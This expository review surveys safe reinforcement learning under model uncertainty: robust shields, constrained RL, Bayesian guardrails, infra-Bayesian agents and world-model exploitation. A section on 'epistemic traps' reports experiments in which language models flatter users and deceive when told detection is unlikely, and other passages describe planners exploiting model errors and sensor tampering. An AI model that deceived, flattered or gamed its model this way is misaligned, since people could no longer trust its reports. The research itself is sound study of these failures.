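In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use robust MDPs to build shields for environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. They sample every action in every state many times, then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for the probability of each possible next state. The interval excludes probabilities under which the observed count would be too surprising. The designer chooses τ, and the interval contains the true probability with confidence of at least 1 − τ.

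A shield needs all the intervals to be right. With ψ possible transitions, the chance that at least one interval misses is at most ψτ, so the whole set contains the true transition function with confidence at least 1 − ψτ. For 95% confidence over 10,000 transitions, τ has to be 0.000005. For common events, such an interval is about 2.3 times as wide as a single 95% interval, so keeping the same width takes only about five times as much data.

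Rare events require more data. If the robot falls 20 times in 20,000 recorded steps, a single 95% interval for its chance of falling runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0015 per step. The worst-case risk over 50 steps is then 7.4%, so the designers can't prove that it is below 5%. They could typically prove this after about 14,000 steps if the true chance were 0.0005, but would need millions of steps if it were 0.001.

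Samples alone cannot show that a transition is impossible. If 1,000 trials of an action never lead to a fall, the 95% interval for the probability of a fall still extends to 0.37%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer already knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. Under the second assumption, they can rule out unseen transitions once the observed ones account for enough of the probability. For an action that always has the same result, with τ at 0.000005 and a minimum probability of 0.001, this takes about 12,900 samples. A one-in-a-million hazard would violate the assumption and would probably not appear in the samples.

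### Spending a budget of risk

The shield first calculates β(s), an upper limit on the probability of breaking the requirement from state s when the agent minimizes that probability and the adversary maximizes it. This is robust value iteration with the roles reversed. β is 1 in any state where the requirement has already been broken. If β at the starting state is above the permitted probability p, no shield can be built.

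Otherwise the agent starts with a risk budget of p. Whenever it acts, it also assigns each possible next state a budget of at least that state's β. The shield allows the choice only if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no larger than the current budget. The average budget therefore never rises, and since a violation always requires a budget of 1, the probability of a violation can't exceed p.

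Suppose a robot on dry floor has a budget of 5%. A shortcut puts it on ice with a probability between 0.02 and 0.04, and otherwise returns it to dry floor. β is 50% on ice and 1% on dry floor. The shortcut needs a budget of at least 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 1% = 2.96%, so the shield allows it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' software adds the unused 2.04 points to the budget of every next state, so a robot that returns to dry floor has 1% + 2.04% = 3.04% left. It can take the shortcut again, which leaves 1.08% if it returns to dry floor. The shield then lets it choose the shortcut with a probability of only about 4%.

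A shield that keeps a fixed list of allowed actions for each state would have to ban this shortcut, because a robot that was always allowed to take it might keep taking it until it fell. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues know of only one earlier shield for robust MDPs, which used such lists. They describe that shield as sound but overly conservative.

They prove that their own shield is sound, meaning that every policy it allows meets the requirement under every transition function in the set, and optimal, meaning that it allows every policy that is safe throughout the set. If β is calculated only approximately, the agent may lose some return, and the paper bounds the loss.

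Optimality is relative to the set. A policy that is safe in reality but unsafe under some other member of a wide set remains blocked, and the agent can lose reward as a result. A second theorem limits this loss. If β is exact and the total return always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH)

Here η is the largest total variation distance between the truth and any member of the set, and H is an upper bound on the expected number of steps until the run either breaks the requirement or can no longer break it. κ is the gap between the permitted risk and the worst-case risk of the safest policy. For a delivery that takes 200 steps, with η at 0.0001 and κ at 0.02, the limit is B, which is too large to be very useful. Reducing the limit to a tenth of B would require a set about 19 times tighter, and therefore roughly 360 times as much data. The safety guarantee doesn't depend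 on this formula, so a designer with little data can still have a sound shield, although the agent may not be useful.

### Results in six environments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shields in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game.

| Environment | States used by the shield | Requirement | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 1,040 | Use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 |
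| Media streaming, random danger | 2,222 | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid | 225 | Never touch a bomb | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid with medics | 4,950 | Reach a medic within 10 steps of touching a bomb, and stay for a step | 0.99 |
| Pacman | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 |
| Slippery Pacman | 4,624 | Never meet the ghost | 0.5 |

They compared four shields. Two were robust, one for each way of handling unseen transitions. The third used the true probabilities, and the fourth used point estimates, which took the observed frequencies as exact. The learned models used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, and the robust ones had an overall confidence of 95%.

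The robust shields met the required safety probability wherever there was enough data to build them. With few samples, they were more cautious than necessary, so the agent stayed well above the required probability but earned less reward. As the number of samples increased, its reward approached what it earned with the fully informed shield. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave sets of models so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

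The point-estimate shields frequently broke the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes, often while earning high rewards, as in Pacman. This failure is likely because an agent that gains reward by taking risks will take all the risk it is allowed, so even a small underestimate of the danger puts it over the limit. The agent also gains most from the actions whose danger the estimates understate most, which is another case of model exploitation.

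The experiments are a rougher check than the proof. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that avoids the ghost 90% of the time has a 21% chance of avoiding it in all 15. The reported figures are averaged over training and three runs, which reduces this uncertainty, but the theorem is still the main support for the 95% figure.

### Guarantees for the final policy and during learning

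Robust constrained reinforcement learning is an alternative that doesn't need a shield. The agent maximizes its worst-case reward subject to limits on its worst-case costs, and the guarantee applies to the trained policy. These limits are usually on expected total cost, not the probability of a violation.

The standard training method turns each constraint into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight until the constraint holds. In ordinary constrained MDPs, the best value found this way equals the best value under the constraint, a property called strong duality. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show that strong duality can fail when there is an uncertainty set of models.

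In the paper's example, an agent earns reward in one state but must also collect credit in another, and each attempt to move from the first to the second succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The adversary uses 0.75 to calculate the reward and 0.25 to calculate the credit, although no real environment has both probabilities at once. With these numbers, every penalty weight favors either always trying to move or never trying. If meeting the constraint requires trying only some of the time, no weight makes the right policy the best one. The paper puts the resulting gap in value at 21/22, but that figure is for a required credit of 1, and no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9. For a required credit of 0.1, which is achievable, the paper's formulas give a gap of about 0.03 on a return of 1.73.

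Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm without penalties. When a policy breaks a constraint by more than a set tolerance, the next update tries to reduce that violation. When all constraints hold, the algorithm records the policy and tries to improve the reward. It returns the best recorded policy.

They prove that the returned policy breaks no constraint by more than the tolerance. Part of the tolerance shrinks with more training, but another part is proportional to the width of the uncertainty set and never goes away. The guarantee therefore weakens as uncertainty about the model grows, which is when designers need it most. An earlier version of the paper left out the part that depends on uncertainty, and the researchers added it after a discussion on the review site OpenReview exposed the error.

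In one test, Ma and colleagues trained agents on a grid where every move worked as intended and then made the floor slippery. The ordinary method had learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the constraint on a slippery floor, while the robust method had learned a longer, safer one. In another test, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and gravity could be 20% stronger than in the training model. The robust policy broke the limit much less in the worst case.

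None of this protects the agent while it learns, since the algorithm goes through unsafe policies before it reaches a safe one. Other methods have the same limitation. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) proves that its method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of samples, so making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many samples. The paper also assumes that for every transition function in the set, some policy satisfies the constraints with a margin.

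Violations during training may not matter if the agent trains in a simulator, but they do matter for a robot that learns by acting in the real world. A shield is the stronger tool for such a robot because its guarantee holds from the first shielded episode. But the guarantee doesn't cover the earlier phase of collecting samples, when someone has to try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

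### Planning with the wrong odds

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) tested robust planning on the gambler's problem, in which a gambler tries to reach a target sum through a series of bets, choosing how much to stake each time. The planner assumed that each bet wins with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and then played games with other win probabilities. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones.

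When the assumed probability was at least 0.5, the ordinary planner staked everything on a single bet, and its success rate fell sharply when the real odds were lower. The robust planners made a series of smaller bets, and their success rates varied less with the real odds. Dam and colleagues attribute the difference to this more cautious betting.

Small bets are safer than one large bet only if each bet is more likely to win than lose. A gambler who has half the target can stake everything at once or repeatedly stake a tenth of the target. If each bet wins with probability 0.6, the single bet reaches the target 60% of the time and the small bets reach it 88% of the time. If each bet wins with probability 0.4, those figures fall to 40% and 12%. Small bets also succeed more often when the probability is 0.8, so the ordinary planner's single bet was probably not the best plan even in its own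 model.

A second test by Dam and colleagues supports this suspicion. Their agent had to cross a frozen lake, where it could slip on any move. When the planners assumed a slip probability of 0.3 but the real one was 0.5, the ordinary planner succeeded 7% of the time and the best robust planner 20%. But when the real probability was also 0.3, the rates were still only 10% and 35%. With a correct model, no robust planner can earn a higher return than an ideal ordinary one, so much of the advantage probably came from compensating for a weak search rather than from tolerating a wrong model.

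### The cost of caution

Shazman and colleagues provide a cleaner measurement, also on a frozen lake, because they included an ordinary planner with the correct model, which earned an average return of 0.249. They then gave the planners a model that overstated the chance of moving in the intended direction next to holes in the ice. When the model overstated this chance by 0.2, the ordinary planner's return fell to 0.123, while the robust planner earned 0.171, recovering a little over a third of the loss. When the model overstated it by 0.1, the two planners were about equal, at 0.172 and 0.177.

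Caution can also make performance worse. In a second test, planners balanced a pole on a moving cart using a model that left out extra random disturbance in one narrow zone. When the disturbance was small, the robust planner did worse than an ordinary planner with the same wrong model. It outperformed the ordinary planner only as the disturbance grew.

In these tests, Shazman and colleagues gave the robust planner information that a designer would rarely have. They gave it the maximum size of the model's error, and they applied the worst-case calculation only where the model was wrong. They acknowledge that the size of the error is hard to estimate in practice.

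A designer who doesn't know where the model is wrong has to be cautious everywhere, which can greatly shorten the agent's effective horizon. If the adversary can send the agent to a worthless final state with probability 0.1 at every step, and the model's predictions are otherwise certain, the effect is the same as multiplying the discount factor by 0.9. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 then has an effective horizon of 9 steps instead of 100. Ruling out impossible transitions avoids much of this loss, because the adversary can no longer move the agent from the middle of a dry floor straight into a hole.

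Otherwise, reducing caution requires more data. The bomb grid has 225 states and five actions, so collecting 20,000 samples for each state-action pair takes 22.5 million samples. That is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot taking ten actions per second would need 26 days without a break, even if it could start each trial in any state.

### What has to be true

The robust guarantee applies only if the true transition function is in the set, and the confidence level allows for some chance that it isn't. For the Pacman shield, the permitted risk is 5% per game and the confidence is 95%. Before anyone collects the samples, the chance of breaking the rule in a given game is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. An unlucky sample produces a shield that may be unsafe in every game, whereas ordinary bad luck affects one game at a time.

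The states also have to include everything that affects the danger. The Pacman shield leaves out the coins, which keeps the number of states manageable and is harmless as long as the coins don't affect how the ghost moves. If the ghost sped up as the coins ran out, as one does in the original arcade game, the same shield could fail. When a variable is missing, more data can even make the set of models worse, by narrowing it until it excludes the true value. If the falling robot's designers pool a million steps from wet and dry rooms, their 95% interval will run from about 0.00094 to 0.00106, which excludes the true chance of 0.002 on wet floors. With only a few hundred steps, the interval would probably be wide enough to include it.

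The safety labels also have to be right. The shield's requirement refers to labels such as "bomb" or "medic", and the proof covers many transition functions but only one labeling. If the map marks a bomb as empty floor, the shield will let the agent walk over it any number of times without using any of its budget.

Finally, the samples have to come from the environment where the agent will act. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled the same simulated environments in which they tested the shields, so their confidence level applied to those tests. If a company samples a simulator and then deploys a physical robot, the 95% confidence applies only to the simulator. Each additional sample narrows the set around the simulator's probabilities, so if those are even slightly wrong, enough data will exclude the real robot's probabilities from the set.

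## When reality lies outside every model considered

A Bayesian learner can also exclude the true environment before seeing any data. It starts with a list of candidate models, and if the true environment is not on the list, no amount of evidence will add it. Bayesian safety guarantees therefore usually depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is on the list.

### Certainty about a false model

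A Bayesian learner gives each candidate model a prior weight. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. A weight that starts at zero stays at zero, so realizability requires the true environment to have a positive prior weight.

Suppose the falling robot's designers consider two models, one with a 0.001 chance of falling per step and one with a 0.005 chance, and weight them equally. The true chance is 0.002, so the robot falls about 20 times in 10,000 steps. Each fall favors the 0.005 model by a factor of 5, but each of the 9,980 other steps slightly favors the 0.001 model. After 10,000 steps, the odds are about 2,600 to 1 in favor of the 0.001 model. After 20,000 steps and 40 falls, they are 6.6 million to 1. The 0.001 model puts the risk of falling during a 50-step walk at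 4.9%, just within the 5% limit, while the real risk is 9.5%.

The records do contain a warning, because a fall chance of 0.001 would produce 20 or more falls in 10,000 steps only about 1 time in 300. But the weights only compare the candidates with each other, so they don't show that both fit badly. If the designers had given the 0.002 model a prior weight of one in a million, it would typically have overtaken the others after about 34,000 steps.

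A learner without the true model may also never settle on one model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two models, one biased toward heads and one equally biased toward tails. If the biases are 60–40, each flip changes the odds between the models by a factor of 1.5. After 1,000 flips, a surplus of 32 heads or 32 tails is typical, which gives odds of over 400,000 to 1. The surplus keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner becomes almost certain of one wrong model, then of the other, infinitely often.

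Designers can't ensure that the true world is among the agent's candidate models just by listing more of them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any class of models containing an exact description of the physical world would be intractably large, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent. A good approximation may be enough if it is accurate in every state, but they note that realistic approximations often become inaccurate outside particular regions.

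### A bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that blocks an action when its probability of harm is too high. The candidate theories give different probabilities, and if the guardrail averages them, the other theories may outweigh the true one. Their guardrail therefore searches for a theory that is cautious but still plausible.

Their first theorem assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight (its weight after the evidence so far) and predicted probability of harm. Let w and h be that theory's weight and harm probability, and w* and h* those of the true theory. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

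w*·h ≥ w·h ≥ w*·h*

The first inequality holds because w* is the largest weight, and the second because the guardrail chose the largest product. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*, so the guardrail no longer understates the risk. The proof uses the true theory's positive prior weight twice, first to show that this theory eventually has the largest weight and then to divide by w*. The theorem does not determine how much data is enough.

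The second theorem drops the assumption that observations are independent, which rarely holds for an agent because its actions affect what it observes. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability that any of the kept theories assigns. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1−δ this estimate is never below the true risk, however long the agent runs.

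The proof shows that when the data come from the true theory, the expected value of 1/w* never rises. The chance of w* ever dropping below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, so the true theory probably stays on the list. If w* starts at zero, 1/w* is infinite from the beginning and no positive α meets the condition.

With α = 0.0001, this guardrail would still keep the 0.005 model after 10,000 steps. That model predicts a 22% risk per walk, so the guardrail would block the robot's walk. By about 12,000 steps it would typically have dropped that model and would allow the walk because of the 4.9% estimate, so the extra data would have made it less safe.

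Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an agent that chose among ten options for up to 25 steps. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the run. The tests used 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely triggered an explosion but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked very little and the agent often triggered an explosion. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so these tests measure how much reward is lost to caution when realizability holds.

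Bengio and colleagues compare a true theory, which predicts when harm occurs, with a false one, which predicts when a sensor records harm. The two make the same predictions until the sensor fails, so earlier evidence can't separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until that failure, so it could block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether similar bounds could work with partial theories, which would remove the need for one model that is right about everything.

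### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds the caution into the planner. The agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction β of the total weight. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among those models. It can also defer to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. It always defers when every policy has a worst-case return of zero, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor would do better.

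Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, within a limit on how hard E is to compute. With probability at least

1 − (1−β)/(c·w)

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is a constant that depends on E. The designers don't have to define E or be able to recognize it.

The proof uses a copy of the true environment, changed so that if E happens, all rewards are zero from then on. The copy and the original make identical predictions until E happens, so the copy's weight stays at c times the original's. As in the work by Bengio and colleagues, the true environment's weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the copy therefore stays among the models the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then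 picks another plan or asks the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter see their agent as having an advantage over robust MDPs, whose uncertainty sets require some knowledge of every state, including the disastrous ones. Their agent can avoid a disaster it has no data about.

But the copy is among the agent's models only if the true environment is, and the bound is meaningless when w is zero. A small w is also a problem. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires 1−β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that evidence raises the weight of the true environment. If the true environment is missing, a copy of some approximate model might serve the same purpose, but its weight can shrink toward zero as the approximation's errors accumulate.

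They defend the realizability assumption by pointing out that the class of models can be enormous, for example every environment that a computer program could simulate. But nobody could run an agent that uses a class that large. A more practical class would limit computing time and memory, and the theorem would then assume that the true environment fits within those limits. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, doubt that any tractable class could contain the real world, because the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

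Cohen and Hutter prove that if the assumption does hold, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor despite its pessimism, and asks for help less and less often. They give no bound on how long this takes.

### When behavior confirms the wrong model

An agent with a wrong model may act in ways that hide the error. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the stable outcomes of such an agent's learning. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the best fit, among the models it considers possible, to the data the policy produces. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the model's. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the idea to MDPs, where the fit depends most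 on the states and actions that occur most often under the agent's policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a corridor or a courtyard. Its designers assume that a gate always blocks exactly one of them, so in the robot's model the two success rates add up to 100%. In reality there is no gate, and deliveries succeed 60% of the time through the corridor and 90% through the courtyard. A robot that always uses the corridor sees 60% of its deliveries succeed, which fits its model perfectly. It infers a rate of 40% for the courtyard, so it stays with the corridor.

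Occasional exploration doesn't help. If the robot tries the courtyard on 10% of its trips, the best-fitting model still predicts a 55% success rate for the corridor and 45% for the courtyard, even though the robot sees nine in ten courtyard deliveries succeed. The best-fitting model favors the courtyard only if the robot uses it on more than 20% of its trips.

*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) reports that, under moderate conditions, Bayesian learning with misspecified models in an MDP converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) characterizes these equilibria with linear programs, which could let designers look for bad ones in advance. In the paper's numerical tests, a learning algorithm converged to the best-fitting model, which is still wrong if none of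 the models considered is true.

### Epistemic traps

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Its first theorem uses the same mathematics as the delivery robot example. A language model can agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and it wrongly assumes that the approval rates for the two responses add up to 100%. The model's long-run behavior depends on whether each true rate is above or below 50%.

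| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Stable behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Correcting |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agreeing |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either one |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Neither, so the agent keeps switching |

An agent with the right model would choose the response with the higher approval rate, but rewarding honesty more than flattery doesn't guarantee that the misspecified agent will be honest.

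The second theorem concerns deception. In the experiment based on it, the agent receives a reward of 10 for an honest action, 100 for a successful deception and -100 for a detected one, so deception has the higher expected reward only if the chance of detection is below 45%. The agent can consider only a limited range of values for this chance. If the whole range is below 45%, the agent always deceives, even if it is caught every time, because its estimate cannot rise above the top of the range. If the whole range is above 45%, the agent is always honest, even if deception would never be detected.

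If the range includes values on both sides of 45% and the true chance is above 45%, honesty is an equilibrium. Xu and colleagues still classify deception as "rationalizable" in this case, because an honest agent collects no evidence about detection and could remain optimistic about avoiding it. They prove that all persistent behavior is rationalizable, but they don't prove the converse. An agent that kept deceiving here would learn that deception was a bad idea.

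Both theorems were tested on six language models, which made 50 choices in a row and could see the last ten results. In the first experiment, the models almost always corrected the user when only corrections had a high approval rate. Their behavior varied most from run to run in the less clear-cut cases, and they switched between options most often when both approval rates were low. This fits the theorem, but an agent with a correct model and a memory of ten results might also switch often between two poor options.

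In the second experiment, the researchers set the models' beliefs with a system prompt. Models told that the risk of detection was low deceived nearly every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Those told that the risk was high almost never deceived, even when detection was impossible. Models given a range from 10% to 60% deceived at rates in between. The models may have been following the prompt instead of fitting a restricted model to the evidence, so the result only weakly supports the theorem.

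The experiments provide little evidence about explicit planners. The theorems apply more directly to these planners than to language models, because a planner fits a model and then optimizes against it, and engineers can read the permitted range of each parameter in its code. If the code caps the estimated chance of an accident at 10%, no number of accidents will push the estimate higher. But both theorems cover only one-step choices, so designers of a planner that moves through many states would need the version of the theory for Markov decision processes (MDPs).

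### Sets of distributions as models

Infra-Bayesianism is the main theoretical attempt to avoid assuming full realizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* traces it to Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda. As in a robust MDP, each model assigns a set of probability distributions, here called a credal set, to each action, and the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. A model counts as true if the real distribution is always in its set, even if the environment changes over time or reacts to the agent.

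The falling robot could consider one model in which its chance of falling is between 0 and 0.003 per step and another in which it is between 0 and 0.01. If the real chance is 0.002, both models are true. The second is also true of the robot whose motor heats up, though neither model describes the motor. Unlike in an ordinary robust MDP, where the designers fix one set in advance, the agent learns from experience which of many sets to rely on. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that uses ordinary probabilities for objects and wider sets for people, who are harder to predict.

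Guarantees in this theory usually limit regret. A true model implies a guaranteed value, v, the average reward the best policy earns in the worst case the model allows. Regret over T rounds is T·v minus the agent's expected total reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's long-run average reward is at least v. When several models are true, this holds for the one with the highest v.

A model that allows every outcome is always true, but its v is the lowest possible reward. Designers therefore need models wide enough to contain reality and narrow enough to guarantee something useful. If every useful model is false, the agent has no useful guarantee, just like a Bayesian learner that doesn't include the true model among those it considers.

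Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for repeated one-step choices. Appel and Kosoy tightened some of these and extended the theory to robust MDPs in which the agent doesn't know the set. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their regret bound is proportional to

H · √(S³·A·T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With ten states, two actions and ten steps, and ignoring the constants and logarithms, it takes 20 million episodes to bring the average shortfall below 0.1, where a whole episode is worth about 1.

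Their method for learning which sets to rely on works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who profits on average if the model is true and the market's predictions fall outside the model's set. Total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the market's predictions must end up mostly consistent with every true model. An extra bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the predictions from being too optimistic.

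These bounds ignore computing time. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows with √T in their robust MDP setting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies the question for one-step choices. It counts a learner as efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^c for some fixed c < 1.

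A more serious limitation for safety is that low regret doesn't rule out an early disaster. The robust MDP result assumes that every episode starts afresh, so the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and Hutter point out that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent and tested it on choices between two arms. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and instead planned for the worse case. When 99% of worlds were risky, it suffered the catastrophic loss in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that put the probability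 of a risky world at 1% suffered it in 65% of runs, while one that used the correct 99% matched the infra-Bayesian agent exactly.

When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6 because it chose the worse arm 99 times. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4.

These tests involve a bad prior, but both the misinformed Bayesian agent and the infra-Bayesian agent had the true world among their hypotheses. The Bayesian agent gave risky worlds a weight of 1% and would have learned the truth from a single loss of 1,000, too late to avoid the catastrophe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time, and their agent handles only small problems without states, so it can't yet plan more than one step ahead.

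## Experiments with planners that learn their model

Planners built from neural networks can handle problems far too large for the infra-Bayesian agent, such as controlling a robot arm from camera images, though usually with a weaker guarantee or none. Researchers train the world model on recorded experience and test the planner in a simulator. They can then run the same plan in the model and the simulator and measure how much the results differ.

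In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a shooting game. The agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters from firing in the model but not in the real game. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues limited the damage from model errors by keeping simulated runs short and starting each one from a state the agent had visited in the real environment.

### Missed grasps that succeed in the model

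*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) found similar exploitation in a recent planner, RP1. RP1 starts with a blank plan and improves it over several rounds. In each round, the world model predicts where the plan leads, a second network (the critic) estimates how many steps would remain to the goal from there, and a third network revises the plan. RP1 needs only nine runs of the world model per decision, while the strongest conventional planner in the comparison uses 9,000.

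The world model stayed fixed during RP1's training, so any revision that brought the predicted outcome closer to the goal counted as an improvement, whether or not it would work in the simulator. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a cube and put it down somewhere else. Looking at RP1's failures, Sommer and Schilling found that one of their two world models, LeWorldModel, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it. A better search can't fix this, because the model already predicts that the plan will succeed.

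They instead repaired the model by running the trained planner in the simulator, retraining the world model on the resulting runs, including the failures, and then retraining the planner. With goals 25 steps away, success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other world model, PLDM. PLDM's failures therefore fell by more than half, from 14.7% of episodes to 6.7%. The paper emphasizes an adjusted score, because an arm that does nothing already succeeds in 56% of these episodes. As a share of the remaining 44 points, PLDM's score rose from 66.6% to 84.8%.

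The false grasps also became much rarer in LeWorldModel. However, every kind of additional data helped the retrained planner, so removing the exploited errors may not explain the whole gain. Sommer and Schilling tried two rounds of repair and kept the one that did better in validation, which was the first for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM. They leave open when exploitation will recur. Each repair gives the planner a new model to optimize against, which may have its own errors.

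Some failures in these experiments came from how the planner scored plans rather than from wrong predictions. Many planners score a plan by the distance, in the model's internal representation, between its predicted end state and the goal. In the TwoRoom task, two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close by this measure even though the route between them is long. With LeWorldModel and goals 100 steps away, the conventional planner succeeded 13% of the time when it used this distance and 73% when it used the critic.

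Sommer and Schilling prove that better prediction doesn't solve this problem. Stretching the internal representation along one axis changes the distances but leaves every prediction correct, so which of two goals is closer can differ between two perfect world models. The error is in how the planner scores its plans, not in the transition function, so a failed episode doesn't by itself show that the planner exploited its model.

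### Repairing a model by comparing imagined runs

Collecting failures for retraining requires letting the agent fail, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be elsewhere. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the model by showing people two runs it generated and asking which is more physically realistic. The wording of the question matters. Suppose the model lets an agent pass through a maze wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. People judging realism will reject this shortcut, but people judging how well the agent did the task may prefer it, which would reinforce the error.

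The model assigns each imagined run σ a log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its transitions:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)

The probability that a person prefers run σ to run τ is then modeled as

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(τ) − ℓ(σ)))

Training adjusts P̂ to make the recorded choices more probable. If people keep rejecting runs that pass through walls, the model assigns those transitions less and less probability.

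A single comparison contains little information about a whole transition function. When the method learned the function from scratch, it needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and chooses comparisons using an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. Most comparisons begin in states where these models disagree.

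With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10×10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons from evenly sampled starting states raised it to 93.2%. In 20×20 mazes the advantage was smaller, with 94.9% for RENEW and 93.2% for even sampling. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the trained model, while even sampling made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that comparisons in regions the model already predicts well can overwrite correct predictions.

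In the main experiments, the comparisons came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the results don't show how well people would do. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model from evidence about the planning and behavior that depend on it, and RENEW's main results concern only the model. A planner can still exploit errors in a highly accurate model. In a maze with 400 combinations of position and move, 97.2% accuracy leaves about 11 wrong predictions, and one is enough to mislead a planner looking for the shortest route if it predicts a shortcut through a wall. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement can also miss errors that all members share, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

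### A planner with little sign of exploitation

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a much smaller gap between prediction and result. The method is a form of model predictive control, in which an agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again from the new state. Dream-MPC takes five candidate sequences from a trained policy, adjusts each slightly to raise its predicted return, and uses the best.

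Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They think this is probably because the planning horizon was short and the agent replanned at every step, but they didn't test either explanation.

This case differs little from RP1's false grasps in plan length. RP1's plans covered 25 simulator steps. The version of Dream-MPC tested here planned 15 decisions ahead and held each for two steps, so its plans covered 30.

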